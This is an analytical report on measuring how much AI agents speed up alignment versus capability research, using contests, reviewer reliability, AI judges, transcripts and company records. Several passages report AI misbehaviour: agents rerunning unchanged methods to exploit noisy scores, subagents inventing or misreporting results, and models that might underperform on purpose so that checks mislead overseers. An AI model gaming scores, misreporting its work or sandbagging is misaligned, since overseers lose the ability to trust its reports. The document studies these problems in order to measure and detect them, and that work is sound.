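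More importantly, the researchers could not iterate. If a proposal set the learning rate too high, its score stayed low, whereas an agent could fix the same problem in its next attempt. Chen and colleagues say that this is why they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and the abstract of a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the human methods as "one-shot". Iteration may explain much of the difference. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it, and they differed mainly in their refinements.

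The agents also had far more attempts. Their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If true quality varies between methods with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of $s$, the winner's score is too high by about

$$2.65 \times \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}}$$

where 2.65 is how many standard deviations the best of 150 normally distributed values lies above the mean, on average. With $s$ at 4 points of headroom and $\tau$ at 8 (both invented), the winner gains 4.7 points from luck. The best of four human ideas, each averaged over three seeds, would gain less than one. For comparison, the winning method for sycophancy closed 26% of the headroom. The noise was at least large enough for the agents to try to exploit it: of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged as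 cheating, 26 were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

An agent's best result can be far better than its typical one. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on problems from published AI research, the best of three runs on one task scored 80.4, while the average was 30.75. How much an agent helps a researcher would therefore depend heavily on how many times they can run it.

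A fairer comparison would test the winners on a benchmark that neither side had used for selection. It could also include a simple baseline. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) gives agents three hours to build an evaluation, then compares their work with 120 questions sampled at random from public sources. The baseline here would be a program that tries 150 random variations on a published method, to show how much of the agents' lead comes from the number of attempts alone.

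The time needed also depends heavily on the quality required. In a larger run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. They reached a score of 11.2 within two hours and 17.1 within a day, but needed most of the week to reach 21.6. A speedup calculated at a score of 11 could be very different from one calculated at 21. Another submission scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Without that check, the agents would have looked even faster.

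The cost of agents doesn't measure how much they speed up research. An agent costs about $4 an hour for model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the graphics chips, while a researcher spending eight hours on one idea costs $1,200. The lower cost is a good reason to use agents, but if Anthropic halved its prices, the agents would cost less without working any faster.

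### How the work might be divided

Chen and colleagues interpret their result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. How much this speeds up a project depends on the parts that people still do.

Suppose that fixing one alignment failure takes a researcher 160 hours without AI: 40 to build and validate benchmarks, 100 to devise and test methods, and 20 to check the best method. With agents, devising and testing takes only four hours of her time for supervision, but checking takes 40 because she didn't write the code. The project now takes her 84 hours, a speedup of 1.9x, even though the agents cut her time on devising and testing by a factor of 25. If a capability engineer had the same project but could use existing benchmarks, the engineer's time would fall from 120 hours to 44, a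 speedup of 2.7x. The capability speedup would be 1.4 times the alignment speedup, even though the agents were equally good at devising and testing methods in both projects.

Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. In the optimisation and physical-science projects of *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, however, agents produced results within weeks, and the two researchers estimate that reviewing those results would take months.

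Human ideas also contributed little to the search. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), they gave each of the five agents a different human idea. The agents began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final results were no better.

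The April experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since agents with different research directions progressed much faster than agents without them. But those directions were vague, and each agent could work out its own version. Agents performed much worse when Wen and colleagues gave them specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. Broad directions may therefore be more helpful to agents than detailed proposals. The August experiment also doesn't show that agents can do without human research, because all its agents began by reading the published literature.

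### The same contest on a capability target

To compare alignment and capability research, an experimenter could rerun the August setup with capability targets such as maths, function calling (using software tools in a prescribed format) and following instructions. The agents, the 30 minutes of training, the 48-hour limit and the ban on copying from stronger models would stay the same. The side check would instead reject methods that made the model less safe.

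The human baseline would need the most changes. In both fields, equally experienced people would work on the targets with and without agents, submit methods to the same scoring program, and revise them after seeing their scores. The experimenter would record how many hours each person took to reach a fixed score on a benchmark that neither people nor agents had optimised for, and calculate the speedup ratio from those times.

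The required score can differ between the two fields. Closing 30% of the headroom may be much harder for maths than for sycophancy, so the experimenter can choose scores that people without AI reach in about the same time. Some people won't reach the required score within the time limit. The experimenter should count those attempts as longer than the limit, because dropping them would make unaided work look faster than it is.

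Experiments that compare alignment and capability research also need a rule for agents that stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, and both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Restarting agents in one field but accepting early stops in the other would bias the ratio between the two.

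The half of the experiment done without AI would cost up to $240,000 at $150 an hour, if two people each spent up to 40 hours on each of ten targets per field. If the logarithm of the speedup varies between targets with a standard deviation of 0.7 (a guess), ten targets per field would be enough to reliably detect only a ratio of about 2.4 or more between the two fields' speedups. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take about 47 targets per field.

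Targets with quick tests would also miss a difference in feedback between the two fields that Chen and colleagues expect to grow. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each test took a day, five agents could try ten methods in 48 hours instead of about 150. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where Chen and colleagues think feedback is easier to get. The share of targets that need long tests should therefore match the share in each field.

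No published study appears to have run matching experiments on alignment and capability research. The closest capability counterpart is *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents have ten hours on one graphics chip to improve a small base model on a benchmark of maths, science, coding, function calling, writing or health advice. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-trained versions of the same models. Agents did better than the developers on the narrow target of function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought a model to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version.

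*TrainExplorer* (2026), which uses the same tests, reports a score of 7.5% for the untrained base models. The best PostTrainBench agent therefore closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, while the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment closed 97% of theirs. The two gaps aren't comparable, so these figures don't show that AI helps alignment research more. Whole teams with far more computing power produced the official versions, whereas the weak-to-strong target is the same small model trained on correct labels. The PostTrainBench agents also had ten hours, while the weak-to-strong agents had 800 agent-hours. PostTrainBench doesn't report how long the work takes people, since it compares its agents with finished models.

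A joint experiment could reuse parts of two other studies. In *Athanor* (2026), agents improve one model on six capabilities at once, without a stronger model to copy from, and a hidden set of questions determines the score. This closely resembles the August runs that tackled ten failures together. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents by running each one three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, all with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 100 steps. A joint experiment could use the same controls to compare fields of research, and the repeated runs would show how much results differ by chance.

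## Scoring research that has no answer key

In the contest over ten alignment failures, a program scored every method, so people and agents competed on the same score. Most safety research has no such program, so someone has to decide when a piece of work is done, and the measured speedup depends on that decision.

Interpretability claims often lack a clear standard to judge them by. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a model that seems to represent "this is a test". She can show that it responds to test prompts and that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. But the feature may be responding to the formal language in those prompts, and nobody has a list of what the model's features represent to check her interpretation against. Conceptual arguments are even harder to judge. For example, the claim that future models will learn to hide their goals is about systems that may not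 exist yet, and experts who have known the argument for years still disagree about it.

### How undetected errors change the speedup

Suppose a safety researcher needs 40 hours per result without AI, and 80% of her results are correct. With AI, each result takes 8 hours plus 6 hours of checking, and 50% are correct. Each correct result therefore takes 50 hours (40/0.8) without AI and 28 hours (14/0.5) with it. Her quality-adjusted speedup, with correctness as the standard, is about 1.8x (50/28). The naive speedup, which ignores checking time and errors, is 5x (40/8).

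Calculating this requires knowing which results are correct, but the researcher only knows which ones passed her checks. If her checks catch half the errors, then out of 100 results produced with AI, she accepts 50 correct ones and 25 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted results are wrong. Each accepted result took an average of 1,400/75, or 18.7, hours, which looks like a 2.1x speedup over the 40 hours a result used to take.

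| Errors that checking catches | Share of accepted results that are wrong | Hours per accepted result | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 28 | 1.4x |
| Three quarters | 20% | 22.4 | 1.8x |
| Half | 33% | 18.7 | 2.1x |
| None | 50% | 14 | 2.9x |

The fewer errors checking catches, the more AI appears to speed up the researcher. The apparent speedup matches the true one only when checking catches three quarters of the errors, because the accepted results are then exactly as reliable as her unaided work.

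This distorts the comparison between fields. Suppose a training engineer has the same working times and error rates as the safety researcher, but a half-hour benchmark run catches every error, with or without AI. The engineer's speedup is 3.0x, which is 1.7 times the safety researcher's true speedup. If the safety researcher catches half her errors, the measured ratio falls to 1.4. If she catches none, it is close to 1, and AI seems to help both fields about equally.

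Undetected errors also waste the time of people who build on them. With AI and half the errors caught, the safety researcher accepts one wrong result for every two correct ones, compared with one for every four without AI. If each wrong result wastes more than 88 hours of later work, AI has slowed the field down.

### Three grades of research

These error rates are easier to estimate for some kinds of research than for others. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how people evaluate it.

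Research is easiest to evaluate when it aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Capability research has many such numbers, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Normal empirical science is harder to evaluate, because scientists also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Carlsmith thinks they have a fairly good record of answering these questions, thanks to further experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Conceptual research has neither, so people can only think about a claim and argue over it, and they tend to keep disagreeing, as in philosophy and politics.

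How hard research is to evaluate depends only partly on whether it is alignment or capability research. Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as normal science, about as hard to evaluate as physics, biology or some capability research. He worries most about the conceptual part, which includes threat models, safety cases (arguments that a particular system is safe) and plans that nobody can test yet. If he is right, how hard alignment research is to score depends largely on how much of it is conceptual. That share can shrink, since researchers now run experiments on questions about deceptive models that were once purely theoretical.

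Work that is hard to evaluate isn't necessarily hard for AI to do. Carlsmith finds current models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. AI might therefore greatly speed up conceptual research without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its equations or find out who wrote it. Researchers judge their colleagues' work both ways, because they usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they have to examine its output more closely. They can also test the AI on tasks they can check, look at its internal workings, and estimate how it will behave on tasks they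 can't check. But a model might do poor work on purpose, and then its record on the tasks they can check would be an unreliable guide to its work on the tasks they can't.

### Expert review

The standard way to judge an output is to ask experts who don't know who produced it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how reliable this is in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two separate committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted a quarter at random would disagree 37.5% of the time, so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by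 chance.

Unreliable reviewing makes differences in quality look smaller. Suppose reviewers are correct three times out of four when they judge whether a result is right. In the worked example, 65% of the unaided results would pass and 50% of those produced with AI, so a real gap of 30 percentage points would be measured as 15.

Using more reviewers makes scores more reliable but takes a lot of time. If half the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects the quality of the work and the rest is independent noise, averaging four reviewers' scores raises the share that reflects quality to 80%. In a trial with 1,600 two-hour tasks, four reviewers spending an hour each on every result would take 6,400 hours, twice as long as the tasks.

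Blind review is also easy to exploit, because AI can produce papers cheaply and a developer may report only the successes. In 2025, the AI Scientist-v2's developers submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. If they had reported only that paper, readers could not have calculated a success rate.

In conceptual work, individual arguments may be easier to rate than conclusions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is sensible. They collected 951 critiques of texts on topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its point was to the text, how strongly it made that point, and how good it was overall.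 For short texts, each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes.

Four raters scored the strength of a critique about approval voting anywhere from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The rater who found the critique strongest also thought its point was less central than two of the others did. Experts can therefore agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about why, so a study that needs a single standard should probably use the overall rating.

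A larger version of the dataset, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments. According to Epoch AI, four to six people independently rated about 50 of them, and from those ratings the dataset's creators estimate that the best possible judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' average rating. That is high for questions without known answers. However, one person rated nearly all the arguments, and experts who agree may share the same mistake. A short critique is also much easier to rate than a whole research agenda.

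### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also introduces a form of expert grading called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

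The researchers ran two of these evaluations, using papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question, from a team that included members of the UK AI Security Institute, was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for graphics chips.

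The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Both graders still rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the tabular paper scored 1.

The tabular paper claimed that no signal inside the model could reveal the loss of accuracy, but the agent had tried only a few signals. The paper's grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". The paper instead recommended a detector that largely repeated published methods. The agent had compared this detector with its own approximation of a rival method, although the rival's code was public.

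In the personality paper, the agent picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "formal", without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. This measure was partly circular, since a model could score higher just by picking up the vocabulary. The paper also conceded that its new method, changing the model's weights, worked no better than an existing method of similar capacity, so it was unclear what problem the new method solved. Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit.

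The agents' main problem was their judgement. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the results, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second attempt at the tabular question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same faults. The researchers found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data contradicted them.

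The agents spent six days on questions that had taken people months, so they would look very fast if measured by time to completion. But they never produced a publishable paper, so their speedup in reaching one can't be measured. Neither measure shows how much a researcher would gain from working with such an agent. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own, so a person who made the main decisions and left the engineering to the agent might save a lot of time.

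The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. Faults such as the circular measure are serious whoever finds them, but two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. A speedup study could reduce the graders' bias by also giving the same questions to people working without AI, then showing graders all the papers in the same format without saying which ones AI wrote.

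### Planted answers

Auditing games have an answer key, because one group trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench*. In a later game run by Taylor and colleagues, teams without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming. A team can play only once with a given model, because afterwards it knows the answer.

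AuditBench avoids this by replacing the teams with an agent, which ends each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An AI classifier then decides whether any guess is correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Its average success rate across all tools was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Someone auditing a real model would have no answer key to check the guesses against, so any measure of the speedup would have to include the time needed to investigate each one.

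Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model. The models also have quirks that nobody planted, and an agent that finds one gets no credit.

A similar method can estimate how well people check AI's work. An experimenter inserts 20 known errors into a batch of analyses written by an agent. If a checker finds 10 of them, along with 25 errors that the agent made itself, she probably caught about half of the agent's errors too, so the agent made about 50 in total. The estimated catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own. A safety team could use this method to find which row of the table in the worked example applies to it.

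Some conceptual questions do have an answer key. DTBench, which Epoch AI also describes, includes 407 questions with objectively correct answers. They concern decisions in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. A good score shows that a model can reason correctly about such cases, but not which theory of rational choice is right. A separate set of questions in the benchmark records which theory a model favours.

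### Predictions, replications and citations

An explanation of a model's behaviour should predict what the model will do in new cases. The researcher with the "this is a test" feature could write down how the model will respond to fifty new prompts once she suppresses the feature, and a colleague could run the prompts and count how often she was right. Half the prompts should be formal but not tests; otherwise, an explanation based on formal language would score just as well.

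The rejected tabular paper shows how much a result can weaken on new cases. Its detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real changes it scored 0.60, losing more than half its advantage over guessing. Testing a result on new cases works best for normal empirical science. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if nobody can test its predictions before judging it.

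Replication, or repeating the work to see whether the same result comes out, catches fabricated and careless results fairly well. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, noticed every time. But replications contain errors too. When the tabular agent repeated its study on a second model, the new result seemed to contradict the first until the agent found a mistake in the statistics.

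A result can also be reproducible without supporting the paper's conclusion. The agents provided code for reproducing their results, but the code did not fix the circular measure or the "proof by example". An independent replication by hand may take as long as the original work, so a speedup study could probably replicate only a random sample from each field.

Citations and retractions come too late to be very useful. A paper may need years to collect citations, and by then the AI that helped with it is obsolete. Raw citation counts would also favour capability research if more people work on it. Retractions only identify errors that somebody has looked for, and a paper with a bad argument usually isn't retracted. A company could get feedback sooner by recording how often later work overturns an internal result within six months. However, results that nobody revisits would then look reliable,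 and those may be more common in safety research.

### AI judges

AI judges could make this grading much cheaper, but they agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. Cooper and colleagues asked models to rank critiques of the same text. For each pair that a model put in the wrong order, they counted an error equal to the gap between the expert's two ratings. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080. Newer models may well do better, but Anthropic also says that raters on LMCA agree with each other more than people agree with models.

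Some of the mistakes are basic. One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry her. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim, but that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which can only be true if Aunt Dahlia is right about what people ought to do. Three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

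Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because developers train reasoning mainly on maths and code, where a program can check the answers. If so, such training may speed up checkable research without making AI a better judge of conceptual work.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that fine-tuning a model on expert ratings made it agree with experts considerably better on critiques it hadn't seen. Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. Some of the improvement remained when the critiques were reworded, so the judge wasn't relying on style alone. A judge like this could screen out bad work, but it may be less useful for telling good work from excellent work.

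The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations also noticed many of the faults the human graders considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, though it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the human graders rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A speedup study should therefore hide the judge's scores from the agents until they have finished.

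If experts also grade a sample of the work, a researcher can correct for the judge's errors. Let $s$ be the share of correct results that the judge passes, $f$ the share of wrong results that it passes, and $q$ the share of all results that it passes. The share that is really correct is then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones. In the worked example, it would pass 80% of the unaided results and 65% of the AI-assisted ones, for an apparent speedup of 2.3x. Correcting the second figure gives (0.65 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 50%, and brings the speedup back to 1.8x. Safety and capability research each need their own expert-graded sample, because a judge that passes a larger share of wrong results in one field would change the speedup ratio even if AI helped both fields equally.

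## Time logs, transcripts and company records

Expert graders can judge how good a result is, but calculating a speedup also requires knowing how many hours it took. AI companies could record those hours during everyday work, without asking anyone to give up AI or do tasks set by an experimenter. The difficulty is estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### Tracking researchers' time

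One metric Chan and colleagues propose is how researchers divide their time. An AI system would categorise what is on each researcher's screen. Eight of the categories are ordinary research activities, such as writing and debugging code, designing experiments, analysing results and attending meetings. Three involve working with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing AI outputs and debugging the AI's behaviour. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category and track them over the months. A large shift from ordinary research to working with AI would be strong evidence of automation.

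Chan and colleagues recommend this metric for tracking automation and oversight, not for comparing safety research with capability research. To compare the two, the company would also have to record which project each hour belonged to, because Python code on a screen looks much the same in both fields.

The categories fit safety research less well. Safety researchers often read model outputs as data. An evaluation builder who reads transcripts to learn why a model scored zero is analysing results, but the software could easily record this as reviewing AI-generated outputs. Safety research would then look more automated than it is. The software also misses thinking done away from a computer, which is probably a larger part of conceptual research than of training engineering.

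Privacy is the main practical obstacle. Software that can distinguish debugging from a meeting can also read private messages and measure idle time. A company could analyze screen activity on the researcher's own machine and keep only weekly totals, but in a safety team of five, even a team average reveals a good deal about each person. Detailed totals can also reveal a company's priorities to competitors, so companies may share only broad totals with outsiders.

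Even a perfect time log doesn't show a speedup, because the company also needs to know what the researcher produced and how long it would have taken by hand. Suppose a safety researcher used to spend sixteen hours a week on coding, and now spends four hours writing code and six directing agents and reviewing their code. Coding has become 1.6x faster if those ten hours produce as much code as the sixteen did, and 6.4x faster if they produce four times as much, but the log is the same in both cases. Her hours could also have changed because she moved to a project that needs less code.

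### Transcripts from an evaluation organisation

Agent transcripts record what the agent produced. METR used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate time savings for seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR builds evaluations of AI systems, so this is rare evidence about people who work on safety.

METR measured the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR used one language model to condense each transcript while keeping the code changes, and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful output. METR told the second model to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up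 agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Long design documents counted only for the time needed to arrive at the design.

The range of about 1.5x to 13x mentioned earlier is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. The person at the top of the range ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may have caused the larger time savings, but it may also have led to more work of little value.

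METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 2x saving from a 20x saving, but not from a 3x saving.

METR considers its figures a soft upper bound for several reasons. In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was longer than the human one. Staff who estimated their own savings at the end of the day also reported smaller savings than those calculated from the transcripts. People work mostly on things they are good at, so they would have needed less time than a generic engineer. Some of the work also consisted of "Cadillac tasks", which staff would not have done without AI. For one staff member, these made up 3.5 of eight pull requests and about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out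 the rest of the working day.

An invented example shows how much these corrections can matter. Suppose someone spends four hours of an eight-hour day with Claude Code, and the model estimates that the output would have taken 24 hours by hand, a saving of 6x. If 47% of the output is worth nothing, the rest would have taken 12.7 hours. If the model's estimates are also 1.5 times as long as they should be, it would have taken 8.5 hours, and the saving is 2.1x. The other four hours go to meetings and reading that AI doesn't speed up, so the whole day's work would have taken 12.5 hours without AI, a speedup of about 1.6x. That figure is somewhat too low, since the output counted as worthless is presumably worth something.

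The method may overstate the speedup for safety research in particular. Someone who spends forty minutes reading an agent's analysis without typing spends most of that time outside the counted windows. If the task had thirty minutes of counted windows and would have taken three hours by hand, the measured speedup is 6x, but including the reading reduces it to 2.6x. A training engineer who runs a quick benchmark instead of reading has much less uncounted time. The model also tends to count a task as successful unless the user complained, so it misses errors the user didn't notice, which are probably more common in safety research.

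The transcripts mostly concern building features, exploring and restructuring code, and fixing bugs. They therefore show how much AI helps with the software side of building evaluations, but very little about how much it helps with choosing what to evaluate or deciding what a score means.

There are no matching figures for capability research. An AI company could produce them by applying the same method to transcripts from its safety and capability teams, but it would need many people because savings vary so much between individuals. If the range among the seven people METR studied is typical, the logarithm of the saving has a standard deviation of about 0.8, and reliably detecting a ratio of 1.5 between the two fields' savings would take about sixty people in each field. Large AI companies already store the transcripts and have that many capability researchers, but they may struggle to find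 sixty people who do safety research.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has published more records of this kind than most companies. According to its R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026. The index is based on a sample of about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic sorted these tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

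The 378 detailed categories would be a good starting point for comparing the two fields. Someone could label each one as safety research, capability research or both, and calculate the index separately for each field. The overall figure isn't enough to compare them. If safety made up 10% of the work, the same overall figure could mean that Claude led none of the safety work and 29% of everything else, or all of the safety work and 18% of everything else.

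Two features of the method could distort such a comparison. Conceptual work leaves fewer records than code does, so a sample drawn from records probably underrepresents it, which would make safety research look more automated than it is. Claude also rates its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Claude's ratings would bias the comparison if it were worse at recognising people's judgements than the files they produce. A company could test this by having the researchers themselves rate a few hundred tasks from each field.

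Separate indices would suggest where to look for a difference in speed, but they would not give the speedup ratio because the scale doesn't measure time.

### What the shares of computing power show

Safety took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of July 13, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D, as Mint reports. These two percentages allow a calculation that doesn't depend on how much of the total was AI-driven. If that fraction is $a$, then

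$$\frac{\text{AI-driven fraction of safety compute}}{\text{AI-driven fraction of other R\&D compute}} = \frac{0.12a/0.06}{0.88a/0.94} \approx 2.1$$

AI-driven work therefore used about twice as large a fraction of compute in safety research as in the rest of AI R&D. This doesn't imply that safety researchers make better use of agents or that AI speeds them up more.

Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute, 25 of them on AI-driven work. Safety teams would then have used 3 units for AI-driven work and 3 for everything else, and the remaining teams would have used 22 and 72. Much of the 72 could be training runs that a few engineers started by hand. Such runs would make the AI-driven fraction of capability compute look small even if capability researchers use agents heavily. If 15% of the research staff worked on safety (an invented figure), safety teams would have used 0.20 units of AI-driven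 compute for each percent of staff, compared with 0.26 for the other teams. By that measure, safety researchers would use agents less than other researchers.

Safety's share of AI-driven compute also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time, and automated monitors checked everything they did. If some of that monitoring counts as safety work, it would raise safety's share without speeding up any research. Anthropic calls its reported shares conservative and, according to Business Today, says some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

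The shares suggest that Anthropic uses agents for more than capability research. But an agent uses as much compute on a failed experiment as on a successful one, and the figures don't show how long people would have taken to do the same work.

### From code output to research output

Anthropic's figures for merged code come closer to measuring output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, but output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice between those years makes no difference. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged.

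Anthropic says that the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a type of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Other steps also limit how much faster coding helps, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company.

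Kwa tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. He assumes that researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. With the Cobb-Douglas function, if code output rises by a factor $M$, value uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

He sets $\beta$ to 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. With $M = 8$, value uplift is $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83x.

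Since coding and the rest of research may not combine in this way, Kwa repeated the calculation with his more general function, in which the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ can vary. With AI, a researcher who divides her time well spends $g^{\sigma-1}/U^{\sigma-1}$ times as many hours on coding as before, where $g$ is the speedup in coding. She produces $g$ times as much code in each of those hours, so her code output rises by

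$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Fixing $M$ at 8 and choosing $\sigma$ determines both $g$ and $U$.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Value uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for thought, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they can only produce 8x as much code if AI has made coding extremely fast. That frees up many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a much smaller speedup can explain the same output.

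The balance is so close partly by luck. For $\sigma$ near 1, the change in the logarithm of value uplift is approximately

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M$ is 2, or $M$ is about 7.4. It is only 0.08 when $M$ is 8, but would be about 1.5 when $M$ is 20, so analysts will need to know $\sigma$ much more precisely as agents write more code. Time logs could help estimate $\sigma$. If the share of their time that researchers spend coding had fallen from 50% to about 17%, the table would suggest a $\sigma$ of 0.5. If the share hadn't changed, the table would suggest a $\sigma$ of 1.

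### Objections to the inference

The most obvious problem is that AI may write longer code for the same work. Kwa's rough central estimate, based on METR's early-2025 trial, is that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. Correcting for this would reduce the 8x increase to about 4.4x and value uplift from 2.83x to 2.1x. He doubts that verbosity explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times. Newer models would have to be far more verbose than their predecessors to explain the later growth.

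AI probably also speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. Kwa models this by giving high-stakes code a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, so if AI speeds up low-stakes coding by 8x, it speeds up high-stakes coding by 2x. Value uplift is then between 2.33x and 2.66x for plausible mixes of the two. Including the adjustment for verbosity lowers it to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

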